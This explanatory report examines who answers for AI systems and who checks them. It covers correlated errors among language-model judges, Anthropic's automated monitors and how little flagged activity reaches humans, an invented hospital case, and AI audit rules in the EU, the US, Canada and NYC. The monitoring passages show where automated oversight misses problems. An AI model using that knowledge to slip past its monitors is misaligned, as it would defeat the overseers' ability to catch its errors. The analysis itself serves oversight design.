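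Some of the correlation arises because capable models deserve higher marks and a capable judge tends to resemble them. When the researchers held accuracy constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges, but remained statistically significant for all of them. The researchers can't say that similarity causes the higher marks, because they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good method for doing that.

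The team also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI reviewers will be least independent when people most need them, because the errors of very capable systems are also the hardest for humans to find.

### When both models are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at more models and asked the simpler question of how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

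| Source of questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. But accurate models made similar mistakes even when they had neither in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Either model would therefore have added little as a second opinion on the other.

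These percentages matter because a judge without an answer key approves a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and the judge would also get 12 of those wrong. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, the judge would approve 4 of them. At the 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues found on Helm, it would approve about 7. The same mechanism made judges overrate models weaker than themselves. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong if it would have answered differently. A hospital that used an old, cheap model to check a newer one would therefore get many false alarms.

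Adding more models may help less than it seems. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each invited the top quarter of applicants to interview. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no invitation. When each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap overstates how far the models shared errors, but it shows that 20 rankings by language models may add little to one.

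A weaker model can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from a stronger one. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike at the start, partly because the weaker model had knowledge that the stronger one lacked. For checking, too, a model with different weaknesses may be a better choice than the second most accurate one.

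Self-preference is less of a problem than it first appeared. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases in which a model favours its own answer because that answer is better from cases in which it favours a worse one. Much of the self-preference of capable models was of the first kind. But when these models got a task wrong, they favoured their own bad answer more strongly than weaker models did. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this harmful bias.

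All these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and those on shared mistakes relied heavily on multiple-choice questions. It is uncertain how well their findings apply to the models of late 2026, which companies ask to judge long records of work with no answer key. More capable models shared more mistakes in the studies, which suggests that the newer models share more still, though longer reasoning may help them judge their own work more fairly.

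### Coverage, cost, consistency and the lack of a career

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can read everything. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. If a person needed ten seconds for each decision, Anthropic would have needed about 18,500 full-time reviewers.

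But a system that reads everything can still miss problems. A second system at Anthropic examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. So people see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software selects which ones. If it ranks a serious case 60th, probably nobody will read it. To learn what the software overlooks, staff would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't send them.

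The invented hospital faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Its risk manager re-read 30 of 200 files, which would catch one or two of the ten errors on average. A model that read all 200 and missed one error in five would catch eight. That is a large improvement, unless the errors it misses are all of one kind. If the model never detects sepsis in patients without a fever, the hospital could run it every month for years without finding out.

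AI review also costs less than human review, but the saving is smaller than the software's price suggests. The model might read the 200 files in minutes, while a person would need nearly 67 hours. However, nobody knows how often the model is wrong until someone compares its verdicts with correct ones, which Kim and colleagues recommend doing for each combination of judge and judged model. If two doctors each read 60 files for this comparison, at twenty minutes per file, they need 40 hours in total, and they may have to repeat the work whenever a supplier updates its model. A hospital that counts missed cases every month would soon recover that time, but one that counts them once a year might not.

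A model doesn't tire by file 180, but it will apply a bad definition just as steadily as a good one. If its instructions don't count late flags as misses, it will leave out all six. It also isn't perfectly consistent. Goel and colleagues cite research in which AI judges favoured longer texts, or options in particular positions, as human raters sometimes do. The hospital could test for position effects by submitting the same file twice with its sections in a different order.

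Consistent ratings can also hide doubt. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. A person in that position can report two readings and explain why she leans towards one, but a model that must return a single number for each record can't. The average of ten thousand such numbers looks precise even when the individual ratings are uncertain.

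Finally, a model has an advantage over the owner's colleagues because it can't lose a promotion for giving an unwelcome answer. But the owner might try three models and keep the one that rates his alert most favourably, or reword the instructions until the rating improves. The risk department should therefore choose the model and finalise its instructions before anyone sees a result. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic benefits more from a high or a low figure on the index. A high figure helps promote Claude to customers, but it also gives regulators a reason to worry.

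### Signing what a model wrote

Suppose the hospital's new head of clinical informatics gives a language model the relevant records and the board's five questions about the sepsis alert. Within a minute he has four well-written pages, which he signs and sends. He is accountable for them. The board can't penalise the model, and if someone asks the model in December why it reported nine missed cases in October, it will produce a new explanation that may have little to do with how it reached the figure. Whoever approved the model for this purpose should answer for that choice. If a manager gave the head of informatics ten minutes to sign, the manager should answer for that deadline.

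A manager who signs a document drafted by a model has to check more than she would if her analyst had written it, because the model's draft lacks two safeguards. She could ask the analyst where a figure came from, and the analyst would know that he could lose his job for making one up.

Before he signs a factual statement, such as that the alert "missed 9 of the 40 patients with sepsis", he should trace the number to the records, know what counted as a miss and re-read some of the patient files himself. If the four pages contain 30 such statements and each takes five minutes to trace, he needs two and a half hours. The model still saves him time, because he would have spent much longer finding the 30 facts and writing them up. For many tasks, it is easier to confirm an answer than to produce one.

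Tracing a draft's statements to their sources won't show what the model left out. If it had worked from his predecessor's spreadsheet, which omitted weekends, every figure in the draft would match its source. He should therefore write down what a complete answer must contain before he reads the draft, such as all seven days, the late flags and any hours when the alert was out of service. This also gives him some protection against automation bias, because he is less likely to rely on the draft when deciding what matters.

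The draft may also describe the remaining risk as "acceptable". A model can usefully list the considerations on each side, but a person has to hold that view and be willing to defend it. If the medical director rates the risk, she should write down her verdict and main reason before she opens the draft. Otherwise the draft's reasons may persuade her, when equally fluent reasons for the opposite verdict would probably have persuaded her too.

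Promises need the most care. The hospital's files contain the former head's promise to switch the alert off if it missed more than one case in four, and the model could easily copy this into the answer as if her successor had made it. If he signs without noticing, he has made a promise he doesn't know about, and the alert may already have exceeded that limit. If the draft instead gives the task of switching it off to the IT manager on call, the head has to ask the manager whether he accepts it.

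If the head uses a second model to check the first and save time, he should give it the patient files without the first model's draft, then compare the two models' counts. He should also choose a model from another company and, if possible, one that made different errors on files the doctors have already read. The two models may still make the same mistake, so he would have to read a sample of the files himself, including some on which the models agree.

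His signature would be more useful if it came with a statement of what he had done. Someone could show that "I compared every figure with the records and re-read 30 patient files" is false, but "correct to the best of my knowledge" is true however little he knows. The hospital should also disclose that a model wrote the draft, and keep the draft, the instructions, the model's version and a record of his changes. If the record shows that he opened the document at 4.50 and signed it at 4.58, the board can conclude that he didn't check 30 facts. A lack of changes is weaker evidence that he didn't check, because a good draft may not need any. The board would learn more by asking him to explain, without looking at the document, how he had counted the six late flags.

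## How laws and rules assign the answering and the checking

The board of the invented hospital has so far been free to decide who answers its questions about the sepsis alert and who checks the answers. Laws and official rules take some of these decisions away from organisations. To compare the rules, it helps to ask the same five questions of each:

- Who has to answer?
- Who checks the answer?
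- Who chooses the checker, and who pays?
- Who sees the result?
- What does a false answer cost?

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems, including software that ranks job applicants, scores people for loans or recognises faces. Others are products, such as many medical devices, that need outside approval under older EU laws, or safety components of such products. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

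Most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III can go on sale without an outside audit, although some press accounts suggest otherwise. Article 43 requires internal control, which involves no outside body, for everything on the list except biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by their faces, voices or other bodily features. Under internal control, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as the documentation describes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces these steps. The company then signs a declaration of conformity.

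The company may also conclude that its listed product poses no significant risk and therefore isn't high-risk. It must write down its reasons, show them to the authorities on request, and enter the product in an EU database. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, shortened that entry in July 2026. So one company can decide whether the rules apply, assess its own product and declare the result satisfactory. The Commission can require outside assessments for the rest of Annex III, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether enough qualified assessors exist.

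Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied official technical standards. The assessor is a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved. It must be independent of the provider and must not have helped to develop or market the system. But the provider can choose any notified body and pays it, much as the Gujarat plants chose and paid their auditors. If police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

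In a few cases, the Omnibus prevents providers from choosing the body they pay to assess their systems. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission selects the notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the body directly but can't reward a lenient one with more work, and the Commission can dismiss a body that does the job badly. This resembles the system that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat. It will apply to few products, however, because biometric systems are the only ones on Annex III that need an outside assessment, and national authorities remain responsible for many of the products that older EU laws cover.

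The Act sets a lower maximum fine for misleading a checker than for breaking the main rules. Under Article 99, a company that gives a notified body or an authority false or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching a provider's or deployer's duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €10 million for a false answer and up to €30 million for the breach that an honest answer might reveal. It could be fined for both if the authorities discover both, so lying is attractive only if the company expects not to be caught.

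### What the hospital would owe

If the invented hospital were in the EU, its sepsis alert would probably count as a medical device that a notified body has to assess before anyone can sell it. The Omnibus makes the Act's requirements for AI part of that assessment. The software company would therefore answer for the alert's design, and a notified body of its choice would check the answer. Neither would know how well the alert works on the wards of this hospital, with its own nurses and Sunday laboratory.

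The Act leaves that to the provider and the hospital. Under Article 14, the provider has to build the alert so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital has to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

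These requirements cover about half of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. Competence and training help with epistemic access, and authority is a form of causal power. Article 26 doesn't mention motives, so the hospital could lawfully assign oversight to the head of clinical informatics, who may not want to find fault with his own project. The article also sets no minimum time per alert, although a regulator might read "support" as including time. Green would object that the hospital doesn't have to test whether its overseers notice mistakes. The hospital could comply by training its nurses and giving them a password, without showing them the twenty old cases in which the alert was wrong.

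Article 26 is stricter once someone notices a problem. The hospital must monitor the alert, and if it has reason to think the alert endangers people even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the company and the authorities and suspend the alert. An analyst who discovers that missed cases have doubled since January could therefore trigger the hospital's own legal duty to suspend the alert, and it would matter less whether the former head's promise to switch it off lapsed when she left.

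The hospital also has to keep the alert's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short. Its auditors discovered in September that the figure from March left out weekends. If the hospital had deleted the logs after six months, the auditors might not have been able to recalculate the figure.

The Act requires a second checker only when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" should keep the second person from copying the first one's verdict. But under Article 14, EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. Those authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, and a false match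 can put someone in jail, as it did in Detroit.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to write their own assessment before they first use certain Annex III systems. The assessment covers who could be harmed, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. According to Recital 96, an explanatory note in the Act, the duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services such as healthcare, and some others such as banks and insurers. The deployer sends the results to a regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval.

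Oddly, the hospital would therefore have to assess how software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs affects their rights, but not how the sepsis alert affects patients, because the alert is a medical device and isn't on Annex III. One defence is that a notified body has already looked at the danger to patients, but that body looks at the product, and much of the danger on a ward comes from how people use it.

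The AI Office is to write a questionnaire for these assessments, possibly with an automated tool to help fill it in. The questionnaire should save small organisations a lot of work, but it could also repeat the weakness of the UK's tick-box form, which recorded that a commitment existed but not what it was.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The EU originally meant most of these duties to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and to several countries not yet having set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without those standards, a company would struggle to assess its own compliance.

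A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on August 2, 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to sell the first unit early and then leave the design alone. An unchanged design would be harmless in a lift, but a sepsis alert can become less accurate as patients and treatments change, and the company might put off a thorough redesign to avoid a new assessment.

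### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2025 the Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts had drafted, to show developers how they could comply. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most powerful models, which could cause harm on a very large scale. It asks them to divide responsibility for these risks into four parts:

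- Oversight: the board, or one of its committees, supervises how the company handles the risks.
- Ownership: executives and their teams manage the risks.
- Support and monitoring: an executive such as a chief risk officer helps the owners and watches what they do.
- Assurance: internal or outside auditors tell the board whether all this is adequate.

Ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond closely to the three lines model. The Code adds that the executive in charge of monitoring should not also run research or product development.

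Developers who sign the Code also commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to running their own tests. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer initially decides whether either exception applies, and it chooses the evaluators.

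NPR reports that the EU recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, which is a fair summary of the Code's status. Signing the Code is voluntary, and according to the Omnibus such codes have limited legal effect, so following one doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. A developer who refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and persuade the AI Office of this by other means. Developers who give the Commission misleading information about a model covered by the Code can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The maximum is the same for breaking the substantive rules, so these developers have less to gain from lying than the makers of hiring software.

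A right to an outside evaluator does little good if the evaluator has too little time. SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before its release. It got four, and had already reduced the scope of its work. The AEF-1 standard states that 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The Code calls for adequate time, but a developer in a hurry and an evaluator who wants to be invited back may both call four days adequate.

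### Governments that check their own systems

When a government agency uses AI, the respondent and the rule-maker belong to the same government. The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, set rules for agencies' use of AI in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. If the invented hospital were a federal veterans' hospital, its sepsis alert would almost certainly qualify.

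An agency has to test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the file has to record who accepts the risk. The hospital's medical director would have a similar role.

The reviewer is independent only in that she had no prior involvement with the system. She works for the same agency, which chooses her, pays her and can promote her. The memorandum doesn't require her to have the influence that bank regulators expected of people who challenge a model, so officials could read her objections and go ahead anyway. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, for instance because meeting it would seriously impede the agency's work, but he has to give written reasons and report the waiver to the Office of Management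 and Budget. An agency that doesn't comply is supposed to stop using the system, but it doesn't face a fine.

Canada involves outsiders through its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019. The directive covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a permit or a benefit. A department first answers a long questionnaire, and the resulting score places the system at one of four levels. The levels range from I, where the effects on people are small and easy to reverse, to IV, where they are severe and permanent. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

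The level also determines how many outside experts the department must consult to review the system. Level I requires none, levels II and III require at least one, and level IV requires at least two. The experts may come from another government body, a university, a research organisation or a specialist firm. The department publishes the review, or a summary in plain language, before putting the system into use.

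Publication gives the Canadian review some force. A department can ignore its expert's advice, but journalists and applicants can read it. But the department chooses the expert from a very wide field, and can consult a firm that hopes for more government work. The department's own answers to the questionnaire also determine whether it needs an expert at all. An official who describes a wrongly refused benefit as "easy to reverse" because the applicant can appeal may get a lower impact level than one who considers how the applicant will pay the rent in the meantime.

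### Illinois makes audits compulsory

In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to companies that develop the most capable models and had more than $500 million in revenue the preceding year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar AI safety laws but don't require audits.

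SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets the law's definition, whichever is later, a developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The technology supplier Carahsoft adds in its summary of the law that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

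The "no financial interest" rule can't cover the audit fee, because the developer hires the auditor. It excludes an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but not one who hopes to be hired again next year. So Illinois deals with the threat that Koivula and Tlaie describe, but developers still choose and pay their auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Illinois also has no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks.

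Audits are also limited because they compare each developer with a standard it wrote itself. A developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, then follow it. An audit of compliance can therefore show that a company followed its framework, but not that the framework was adequate. Developers may change the framework as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to fail on one point could lower that standard before the audit, though the public would be able to see the change.

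Even a narrow audit of this kind would require judgement. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic and METR drew different conclusions from much the same data about Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress. An auditor asked whether Anthropic had followed its policy then could avoid judgement by confirming only that the company had a procedure for measuring the speedup and had followed it. But the audit would tell the public nothing about the risk unless the auditor was prepared to disagree about the number.

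Only the attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the publicity from a bad audit would probably hurt a developer more than the penalty.

### California regulates the auditors

California, by contrast, is setting standards for the people who check AI systems but has not so far required anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on September 9, 2026.

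California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. The office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires these organisations to have suitable expertise. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the senator's office reports that the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to start certifying them. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

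Illinois developers will need auditors starting on California's deadline for certifying its first verification organisations, and California's certificates could help them find competent ones. But neither state requires developers to choose from California's list, and certification doesn't change who pays the auditor.

The work can be expensive. According to the same article, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the model METR used was from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Without free computing, a verification organisation would have to charge its clients, find donors or do less.

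California has not yet decided whether to make the checks compulsory. Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and on what counts as an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries that companies might otherwise test their models to reassure the public rather than to find problems. She told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements could prevent this. New York City's experience with audits of hiring software suggests that whether they do depends on what the law requires.

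### The White House Accord

The US federal government has preferred to seek promises from AI companies rather than pass laws. On September 29, 2026, President Trump met executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, who signed the White House Accord. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported.

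Because of the "or", a company could satisfy the wording with either a full audit of its practices or a few tests of one model. The company also selects the outsider and negotiates what he may publish, and it faces no legal penalty under the Accord if his work is superficial.

Still, the Accord seems to have had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with four outside assessors, although Altman's earlier promise might have led to them anyway. A public promise to a president is also awkward to withdraw while he remains interested.

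Congress could replace the promises with legal duties by passing the Frontier Act, a bill that would write testing requirements into federal law and that representatives of both parties support. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement in favour of independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that an international system would be very hard to create before the United States has a national one.

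### What happened in New York City

Most of these rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work. New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception. The city passed it in December 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a "bias audit" within the past year, and must tell candidates about the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit. Fines start at $500, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

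The audit is mainly arithmetic. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women for interview. The auditor divides the women's rate by the men's, which gives an impact ratio of 0.7. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires the employer to publish the ratio, but it doesn't forbid the employer to keep using the tool, even if the ratio is 0.3. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, points out that the audits measure only this type of bias, and only for race and gender.

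Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audits. The students found that 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

Nobody outside these companies can know whether the other 95 per cent were breaking the law. An employer without an audit might not use such software. It might use software but have decided that the law doesn't cover it, for example because a recruiter looks at the score together with other information and makes up her own mind. Or it might be ignoring the law. Depending on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, the number in breach could be anywhere from zero to 373. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is evidence of neither compliance nor a violation.

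The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that equally, but an employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.6 could also decide that its tool didn't count as a decision tool after all, and publish nothing. In Gujarat, many auditors reported false numbers, whereas New York's published numbers could mislead even if every auditor were honest.

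A regulator can demand records that students can't see, so the city was in a better position to find out, but it did not do well. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published his findings in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed companies.

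The Comptroller's auditors repeated one of those reviews. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors looked at the same 32 and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller did not prove 17 violations, and one company may account for several of the instances. But even if only half were real, the department missed most of them.

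Wright and colleagues found that few employers published anything, and the Comptroller found that the official checker missed problems in companies it had specifically examined. An employer could reasonably have guessed that publishing a bad audit was riskier than publishing none. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

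New York's law lets the employer decide whether it has to answer at all, a failure that the five questions don't cover. The EU lets providers decide whether a system on its list is really high-risk, and Canadian departments set their own level by filling in a form. Illinois has a firmer rule, which depends on whether a developer earned more than $500 million last year. An accountant can settle that, and a lawyer would find it hard to dispute. Legislators who want a duty to apply to everyone concerned could use more tests of that kind, though these would sometimes include a harmless system and miss a dangerous one from a small company.

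### The rules side by side

The table leaves out California's two laws, which govern the checkers and don't require anyone to answer. The last column gives the maximum penalty unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Who answers | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who sees the result | Cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: hiring software | Provider | The provider itself | No outside checker | Authorities on request; a database entry is public | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
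| EU AI Act: the sepsis alert | Software company for the design; hospital for its use | Notified body for the design only | Software company | Authorities on request | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| EU code of practice | Developer that signs | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Developer | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | Someone in the agency who did not develop the system | Agency | Mainly the agency | No fine; agency should stop using a system that breaks the rules |
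| Canadian directive | Federal department | One or two experts, except at level I | Department | Public, at least in summary | No fine; internal government measures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer with revenue above $500 million | Independent auditor | Developer | State officials; public in redacted form | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Outside auditor or evaluator | Company | Each company decides | No legal penalty |
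| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer | Independent auditor | Employer | Public, in summary | Fines start at $500 |

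## Who checks the reviewers, and what follows a wrong answer

The New York State Comptroller checked the city's reviews of employers, but he can make mistakes too, and so can anyone who checks his work.

### The regress argument

This difficulty is a regress, in which every step calls for another step of the same kind. It has four premises:

1. Nobody should rely on an answer unless someone else has checked it.
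2. A check ends in a claim, such as "the figure is correct", and that claim is itself an answer.
3. So nobody should rely on a check unless someone else has checked the check.
4. The supply of reviewers is finite, and reviewers who vouch for one another in a circle add nothing.

A board can rely on an answer to the degree that an error in it would probably have come to light, and it needs more confidence to keep a sepsis alert running than to change the layout of a message. The two premises, however, imply that nobody should rely on any answer. The second is hard to deny, since the hospital's risk manager can overlook a missing weekend just as the analyst can. The first is weaker because it treats an unchecked answer as worthless.

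Still, nobody fully repeats the work of the last reviewer in the chain. There are several ways to give her a reason to be careful, and each depends on assumptions.

Random back-checks, like those in Gujarat, take little work even if they continue without end. Suppose one reviewer re-reads a fifth of the analyst's 200 files, a second re-reads a fifth of hers, and so on. They read 40 files, then 8, then one or two. The total never exceeds 50, however many levels the hospital adds. If a reviewer invents ten results, there is an 89 per cent chance that the next person's sample includes at least one. But this assumes that she can't predict the sample, that she faces consequences if caught, and that a second person can repeat the measurement, as with Gujarat's smoke readings.

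Another reply is to use reviewers with opposed interests, as courts do. If a patient dies, the hospital may blame the alert and the software company may blame the nurses, so each will look for errors in the other's account. This works only if both sides can see the evidence and have the skill to use it. It also fails when both sides have a reason to keep quiet, as they do before anyone has died, because both would like the alert to look good.

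Outsiders can check published evidence only if some of them have the time and knowledge, and they can check the answer only if the decisive evidence was published. Readers of METR's redacted November assessment of Anthropic, for example, can't check much.

Liability makes the last reviewer pay for her own mistakes, so she doesn't need a supervisor to make her careful. This works only if her mistakes are discovered, a court can trace them to her, and she has enough assets to lose. A reviewer who wrongly declares that an AI model won't cause a catastrophe might never be taken to court, because the harm could be too large for damages to repair.

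A final public authority ends the chain of checks by deciding the matter. A supreme court can be wrong, but disputes have to end somewhere. People can reasonably accept this if the authority is competent and has to answer to someone else. For instance, New York's voters elect the Comptroller, and journalists can read his reports. The fourth premise is therefore too strict about circular checking. Two friends who vouch for each other add little assurance, but a legislature, a regulator and a press can check one another with no one above them if each would gain by exposing the others' mistakes.

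### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditing has used all of these approaches. Before 2002, the large American accounting firms mostly policed themselves by reviewing one another every three years. They competed for clients, so their interests seemed opposed, but each also had a reason to be lenient because a rival would soon review it.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron. Enron was an energy trading company that hid debts in partnerships outside its accounts. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. A month later, Deloitte published its review of Andersen's quality controls and found them adequate.

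Andersen's staff had meanwhile shredded large quantities of Enron documents, stopping only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, demanded records. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury too loose a definition of the crime. By then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

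Most of those people had never worked on Enron. Andersen's collapse also left only four very large audit firms, and a prosecutor who destroyed another would leave many big companies with nobody to audit them. The threat of liability is less believable when the public can't do without the reviewer. AI evaluation could have the same problem, because only a few dozen organisations do it.

### The regulator that inspects auditors

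Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's members, and a levy on public companies and brokers pays for it, so audit firms do not choose or hire their inspectors. The PCAOB conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 public companies and inspects the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select audits, read the auditors' working papers and publish a report on each firm.

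The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits in Part I.A of these reports. An audit goes there if the firm, when it signed, "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion". In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) warns that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are materially wrong. Inspectors select many audits because they look risky, so this share is not an estimate for all audits.

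*Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) gives the four largest firms' combined rates up to 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) adds the combined rates published on August 13, 2026.

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
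| Unsupported opinions, four largest firms | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In 2025 Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had a rate of 5 per cent, PricewaterhouseCoopers 9 and KPMG 13. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent.

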